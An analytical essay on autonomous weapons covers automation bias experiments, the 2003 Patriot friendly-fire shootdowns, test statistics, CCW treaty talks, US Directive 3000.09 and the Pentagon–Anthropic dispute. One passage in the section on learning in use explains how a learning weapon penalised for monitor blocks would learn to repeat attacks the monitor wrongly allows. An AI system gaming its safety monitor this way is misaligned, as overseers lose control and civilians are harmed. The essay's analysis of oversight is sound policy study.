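A cut-off would work differently inside a weapon. A commander whose estimate exceeds the cut-off can ask a superior for approval, but a munition that has lost its radio link can't. Its designers would have to either prohibit it from exceeding the cut-off or let it do so without approval.

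### How people respond to a machine's advice

Human approval can prevent a mistaken attack only if the person is able and willing to reject what the software proposes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warns that it can make people favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

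Few experiments have tested this on military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong half the time.

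In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials where the advice was correct. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

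The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the number of trials matches nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore don't show that people overruled correct AI advice almost half the time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

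The results are encouraging for training, but they don't prove that it made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they were already much better at the task in practice rounds, scoring 77% while the public scored 52%, little better than guessing. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Nobody in the experiment was tired or under fire.

Real systems may cause more automation bias than this experiment did, because they are right more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 200 proposals and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer sees a wrong one about every four days, after approving about 200 good ones in a row with little reason to look closely. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name, as Lavender's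 users reportedly did, is unlikely to catch it.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew believed it was diving towards them.

Civilian studies suggest that both errors can occur together. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. Fact-checkers and radiologists face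 different pressures from soldiers, but these results are a good reason to measure how well a person and a system perform together instead of assuming that the person will catch the system's mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, which the system's computer misclassified as a missile.

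On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to fire early and to trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

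Other safeguards had already failed without the battery crew's knowledge. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Human approval gave little protection here because the people approving had almost no information of their own.

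Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until somebody returned its launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this limit failed. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. The missile flew towards the false target until its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

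Patriot also defended troops against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, and some 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A system that rarely makes this mistake can still make it in a large share of its engagements. The two shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that they made up 18% of Patriot's engagements.

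Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised by the accidents. He had warned the Army in 1992 about its reliance on the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that some of the skills that officers needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied" over 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

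Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army has since added checks and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley doubts that even well-trained crews can supervise such systems reliably, because they must stay alert through hours when nothing happens and then understand a complex situation within a minute.

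### Calling off an attack and failing safely

Patriot operators can destroy their own missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crew probably never knew that the missile was heading for an aircraft. An abort command works only if somebody notices the error in time and the weapon can still receive the command, which jamming may prevent.

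A weapon that deactivates itself doesn't need a link to be switched off. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines, agreed in 1996, requires this of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Self-deactivation limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't protect people who step on a mine before it deactivates.

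Fail-safe behaviour is what a weapon does when something goes wrong. For example, the Golden Horde bombs fell at a preset location after their commands failed to get through. A drone may be able to fly home, but a bomb without an engine has to land somewhere, and the location chosen as safe may no longer be empty. For air defence, holding fire isn't always safe, because an incoming missile may hit the troops or the city below.

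### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose testers run a weapon 300 times without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

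If a weapon passes all 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, because a weapon that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. If it fails once in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

At an error rate of even 1%, the Patriots would have made 410 mistakes over the 41,000 sorties in Iraq. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 trials without a failure. No military can afford that many live flights, so most of the trials have to take place in simulators.

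The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly over the same range 300 times in clear weather, against the same ten vehicles, they learn very little about how the weapon would perform on a street in the rain. The problem is worse for an adaptive weapon, because its behaviour depends on the order of events, the losses in its group and the enemy's reactions. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations in which it may change its plan.

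### Fixed policies and learning in use

If engineers freeze a learned policy before deployment, their test results apply to it until someone changes it. If conditions change, for instance because the enemy adopts a new kind of decoy, testers can run the same software against the new decoy. When engineers update the policy, they can repeat the old tests before releasing the new version.

If a weapon keeps learning while in use, its test results may apply to a version that no longer exists. Suppose its software changes after every 20 attacks. Even if all 20 go well, they show only that this version's failure rate is probably below about 14%, and the next version starts with no record. A fleet of 100 drones that learn separately may soon be following 100 different policies in the same war, but if they share what they learn, one bad lesson can spread to them all.

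Engineers could instead test the learning process by running it through thousands of simulated wars and counting how often it produces an unsafe policy. This is better than testing a single version, but it depends on how well the simulator represents a war.

As a compromise, part of the software could learn while a fixed monitor enforces the limits. Testers could then measure the monitor's failure rate once, but that rate might not hold if the learning part leads the weapon into situations they never tried. If the learning part also loses points each time the monitor blocks an attack, it will be rewarded for attacks the monitor wrongly allows and will tend to repeat them.

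### The military case for looser limits

Tight limits can lead to deaths on the side that adopts them. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, soldiers on the ground might have died because of the order, which was protecting pilots.

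Lost communications are another argument for looser limits. McDowell and colleagues, who work on command systems for the US Army, expect future forces to fight with jammed or intermittent links and to have less and less time for planning. If a drone needs approval for each attack, an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming its link. A mobile launcher may also fire and drive away before an officer has looked at the drone's images.

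The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles, which are hard to confuse with most civilian objects, and where a delay of seconds can be fatal. Even there, the Tornado case shows that a fast decision can be worse than a slower one. When the target is a parked vehicle or a building, attackers who delay usually lose only an opportunity, though a launcher about to fire is an exception. McDowell and colleagues also envisage a role for people, with software quickly producing and adjusting plans and commanders choosing among them.

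Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a more careful argument for less human approval. In their fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Using this arrangement for weapons would give officers more time for difficult targets, but it depends on the AI's confidence being justified. The Air Force's target-recognition program reported 90% confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time, so human reviewers would not have seen most of its mistakes.

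Militaries could also keep strict limits while the link works and loosen them when it fails. But an enemy with a jammer could then choose when human approval stops, perhaps while civilians are leaving a town on the same road as its troops. A stricter rule would allow a weapon without a link to attack only the particular targets that people approved before launch, so it could not attack any launcher that appeared later.

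## Law, weapons review and the negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty has rules specifically for autonomous weapons, but the states negotiating in Geneva agree that the general law of armed conflict applies to them. Most of that law's written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined it, but its central rules also bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states. The diplomats who drafted the protocol had in mind weapons that keep to one plan after launch.

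### Effects that people can anticipate and limit

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The December 2025 text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would apply this rule to autonomous weapons by prohibiting the use of one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" in the circumstances. It could therefore be lawful to use a weapon over open sea but not over a town.

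Anticipating a weapon's effects is easier than predicting its plan. Suppose six munitions may attack only tanks, for one hour, inside a five-kilometre square of desert. Nobody can predict which munition will hit which tank, but a commander who has good reason to believe that the square contains no civilians can still describe the worst likely result. If the square covers a suburb, the commander can infer much less from the same limits, because the result depends on which tank the software picks, which side the munition approaches from and who is in the nearby houses.

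Singapore told the group that the law is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to a machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore cited commentaries accepting that states assess a weapon by its normal or expected use. Canada suggested adding "reasonably" before "anticipated". Both points are fair, since no artillery crew can predict exactly where a shell will land. But the crew knows how widely its shells scatter, because others have fired thousands of the same type. Testers can gather similar evidence about a learned policy that is frozen before use, but not about a weapon that learns in use.

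The ICRC told the same session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. On this view, a drone that learns to dodge interceptors is less of a problem than one that learns which vehicles to attack. However, the two kinds of learning can be hard to separate, because a drone that learns to hide from radar by flying between blocks of flats also changes where it will fall if shot down.

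### Who weighs the harm, and when

Somebody has to judge whether a particular attack is proportionate. The British delegation described how this might work with an autonomous weapon. People would make the judgements that Article 57 of the protocol requires, and the armed forces would carry them out through control measures, such as limits on where and how they use the weapon.

This works as long as the attack remains the one that people judged. Suppose an officer accepts a risk to a family in a farmhouse because six munitions should destroy the whole missile battery around it. Two munitions crash on the way, so the software reassigns the targets and sends the other four at the most valuable one, a launcher beside the farmhouse. The family is in as much danger as before, but the attackers now stand to gain one launcher instead of a battery, and nobody has judged whether that is acceptable.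 The officer could have prevented this by setting the munitions to break off if fewer than six arrived, but would have had to think of it before launch.

Article 57 also obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A drone pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside a tank may have to break off the attack. A weapon that flies without a communications link can't show its operators such a change, and states disagree about whether Article 57 therefore requires someone to keep watching the target.

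One proposal was that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the system was operating. Singapore said this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Israel made a related objection to the phrase "human judgement and control", which it thought readers would take to mean continuous supervision. It said people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters, plan a mission or activate the weapon. Bangladesh, by contrast, said the draft's reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly" should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

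Singapore's example is convincing for air defence but much less so for a drone that circles over a road for eight hours. A person could check what the drone has found before it attacks, at least while the communications link works. A rule could require supervision whenever there is time and a working link, and exempt weapons that have to stop a missile within seconds. But Canada, like several other states, preferred to leave the degree of control to the people planning the attack, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when they have exercised too little.

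### Who answers for a mistaken attack

The December text provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions. Critics doubt this is enough. An analysis by GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that an accountability gap already visible in drone warfare will widen if no person controls targeting decisions in real time.

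The gap lies mainly in criminal law. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime, and courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. Suppose a weapon replans in flight and hits a bus. The officer who launched it followed the approved procedure, the engineer who trained its target-recognition software left the company two years ago, and the lawyer who reviewed it saw good test results. All three may have acted honestly. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this doesn't cover weapons, which are not subordinates and can't commit crimes.

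The gap is narrower than it may seem from this example. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it often mistakes buses for launchers, can't blame the software. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty, although victims rarely obtain compensation. The hardest cases are those in which people used a weapon properly, but its behaviour had changed since they learned how it worked.

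Investigators of such a case would need to know which version of the software was running, what the sensors had recorded, which parameters applied and who had set them. A munition that explodes destroys these records unless it has transmitted them first. Under the December text, states would set up effective ways to investigate and report incidents, but without the records investigators could learn little beyond what the wreckage shows.

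### Weapons reviews and software that changes

Article 36 of the protocol is meant to identify unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers usually ask first whether a treaty bans that type of weapon. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They may approve the weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

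The article doesn't set a review method, oblige states to publish anything or give an outside body the power to check. The United States isn't a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can rely on well-known facts about bullets, but when a weapon identifies its own targets, they need to know how often it is wrong and under what conditions. The quality of the engineers' tests therefore limits how reliable the legal review can be.

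Article 36 covers a "new weapon", which leaves open how much an existing weapon has to change before it counts as new. States broadly accept that a major modification needs a review. Under the December text, they would review changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Adding a new type of vehicle to the target list would clearly qualify, while repairing the radio probably would not. Retraining a recogniser on new images is a less clear case, because the list of targets stays the same but the weapon may now attack objects that it used to ignore.

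Small changes can also add up. If ten successive updates each raise the rate at which the software mistakes civilian vehicles for launchers by 10%, no single update looks significant, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. Reviewers would catch this only if they compared each version with the one lawyers originally approved, instead of with the previous one.

The threshold was still in dispute in the last week of the talks. On 2 September, Mexico said it shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial", according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Mexico also wanted tests to reflect how unpredictable real combat is. In January, a few participants had pointed out that developers continuously update AI systems, and had asked for new training and technical support after each change, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will,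 a disarmament group that follows the talks.

Reviewing every update would delay needed fixes. If the patch that restored Ukrainian drones' recognition in 2022 had needed months of review, the drones would have kept flying with software that was already making mistakes. Lawyers could instead approve an update procedure in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it approves a described set of future changes to medical software. Any update that passed a fixed set of tests could be released immediately, and any that added a type of target would go back to the lawyers.

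That could work for updates between missions. A weapon that learned in flight would have to test itself against examples loaded before launch, which would not include the new situation that had caused it to change. Lawyers could review the learning process and the fixed limits on it, but they would be approving versions of the weapon that didn't exist yet.

States also disagreed about whether reviews are a duty. Under the December text, states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group in its statement *Box IV* (2026) to delete that phrase and turn the section into requirements. By the last day the draft used "must" for legal reviews, judging by Türkiye's statement in an automatic United Nations transcript. But Türkiye added that "must" only reflects each state's existing obligations, and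 that as a non-party to the protocol it would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

### The clause on mission parameters

The clause on mission parameters matters most for adaptive weapons. Under the December version, a weapon should be unable to change these parameters "significantly" without human intervention, and this expressly includes changes it makes by learning in real time. The clause was one of several measures that states "should" take, along with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The whole text was provisional because the group had agreed that no part would be final until all of it was.

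Reaching Critical Will's newsletter also records concern about the word "significantly". The clause doesn't specify who decides what is significant, or whether to compare each change with the parameters that people set or with the weapon's latest version of them. For example, a weapon might enlarge its search area by 5% an hour because its targets keep moving. Each change is small, but after eight hours the area is almost 50% larger than the one its users approved.

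Without the word, a drone that strays 50 metres over a boundary to avoid a collision might break the rule. Users could prevent this by setting a tolerance before launch, such as letting the drone cross the line by up to 100 metres provided that it doesn't attack anything there. The tolerance then becomes one of the parameters, so the weapon doesn't need to change them.

The stricter version, in which only a human can change the parameters, appears to come from paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, judging by Bonnie Docherty's summary in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). During the final session, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore the reference to limiting the number of engagements. The ICRC also noted that some measures required only that users be able to do something, such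 as limit the area, and said that these should not be weakened further. Canada said that it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is dated 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Türkiye put its reading of paragraph 36(d) on record on the last day, which shows that the subparagraph still contained the clause on mission parameters. Neither Türkiye's statement nor Human Rights Watch's account of the final report shows whether the word "significantly" was restored.

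Türkiye, which exports armed drones, reads 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within authorised parameters, and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. It also said that the text doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Navigation is easy to accept, because most replanning concerns routes. Self-protection could be much broader, because a drone can protect itself by turning away from a missile or by attacking the radar that guides it, and attacking the radar adds a target. On Türkiye's reading, the drone could do so if somebody had authorised that kind of response beforehand.

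### What the final report left out

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and wrote that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version dropped the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mexico had welcomed the inclusion of predictability, explainability and traceability on the Wednesday, days before they were removed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute".

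The ICRC had urged states to keep these requirements, and argued in its August working paper that they worked together with the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. Such a ban is difficult to apply if nobody has to show that a weapon behaves predictably. In the earlier bus example, traceability would have helped investigators find out which rule or version led to the attack. Explainability is harder to achieve because engineers often can't say why a neural network gave a particular answer, and a strict requirement might have excluded most learned policies.

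Some provisions remain. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a meeting in September that people must still be able to understand the use of such weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. He also described the scope as international law applicable in armed conflict, which sounds a little wider than Human Rights Watch's description of it as humanitarian law only. States that want a strict treaty could recover much of what they lost by relying on the requirement to understand a weapon's effects, but other states could argue that ordinary operator training already satisfies it.

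In August, the ICRC wanted to restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which had been removed earlier. The December text had included a looser version, a restriction to "military objects".

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that states begin negotiating binding rules, but the conference did not agree to this. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

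The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. States agreed instead to spend two more years elaborating an instrument. The group of experts will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). States chose the word "elaborate" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

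*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Other counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The ICRC refers to 163 states that backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October. That resolution called for negotiating an instrument, which a state can support without committing itself to a binding one.

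Supporters of binding rules give several reasons. Austria wants legal clarity and fears that many different national interpretations will undermine the law. Panama argues that without human control it will be hard to establish legal responsibility for a war crime. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

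The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier, unlike a tank, can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC also expects that such weapons would spread to police forces, which may generally use lethal force only as a last resort. Its proposed text would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, whether or not it adapts.

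Russia argues that existing law already applies in full and that nobody has given convincing reasons for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It also claims that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent. This is possible in principle, since a more accurate weapon may need fewer shots, but Russia offers no figures. Public evidence about its own V2U drones, which it has kept refining despite civilian casualties, doesn't support the claim.

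The United States has argued that humanitarian law doesn't require human control as such. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Britain accepted this point in 2025 but said that people can't comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects. Britain's answer is stronger in practice, though it doesn't settle how much control is enough. According to CNA, the United States and Russia want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

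Israel's stated objections were narrower. It resisted any suggestion of continuous control and wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law, because a broader phrase might bring in obligations from other fields. The wording affects the ICRC's point about policing, since human rights law sets much stricter conditions for killing.

Campaigners were disappointed, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the decision postponed the problem for two more years. Austria had already warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The states that want a treaty could write one in another forum, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia says that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. Such a treaty would set a standard, but the United States, Russia,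 China and Israel did not join either of the earlier bans, and they are among the states most likely to build weapons that adapt.

### China's position

China has said little that commits it to either side. At the preparatory meeting in September, it welcomed the group's report, supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. At the international summits on military AI known as REAIM, China endorsed the joint declaration at the first summit in 2023 but not the "Blueprint for Action" at the second, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its agreement, and China and the United States did not.

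China's older papers are more specific. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW group, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the whole task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve, learning from their surroundings and extending their abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 it proposed banning weapons of this kind, which it called unacceptable, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

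The last characteristic describes learning in use, which China was one of the first states to single out. But a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A drone that rewrites its own tactics and extends its list of targets would not be banned if its makers fitted it with an off switch. Hardly any military would want to build a weapon it couldn't stop, so China could support such a ban without giving up anything it plans to use.

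### American policy under Directive 3000.09

While the talks continue, national policy does more than any treaty to determine which weapons a state builds. The main American document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, although many people believe it requires such approval.

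The directive requires many autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, along with the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

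Its rules on changes are more detailed than anything in the CCW text. Engineers who alter a weapon after it has passed its operational tests must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. They must also look for any new states in which the weapon can operate and test those separately. If the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the weapon needs a fundamentally different kind of testing, it must go through the senior review again.

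These rules suit a learned policy that engineers freeze and later replace. They would be very hard to follow with a weapon that learned in use, because each lesson would be a change, and nobody could run the regression tests while the weapon was flying over enemy territory. The Pentagon would defeat the purpose of the rule if it argued that changes a weapon makes to its own software don't count as "changes" under the directive.

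The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions. The weapon can still replan, and the rule avoids the problem with "significantly" because any departure from those intentions counts. But the rule depends on somebody turning those intentions into parameters that software can check.

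Because the directive is a policy document, it can change without a vote in Congress. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that Congress pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can use lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds, a person can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. But participants in the West Point experiment had seven or ten seconds to judge the shape of one aircraft, and wrong advice still misled some of them. A person could stop an obvious mistake in five seconds, but could not find out whether a building has become a school.

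### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the law does. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. It said the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

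Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

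OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the president's order. The published terms bar the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The terms cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the contract adds little to existing policy. The Pentagon could also loosen the limit by changing the policy.

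The Pentagon had a reasonable point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Amodei's point about reliability was technical, and a democratic mandate doesn't resolve it. The directive's testing rules are a better way to settle the question, provided that the Pentagon applies them to language models as strictly as to munitions.
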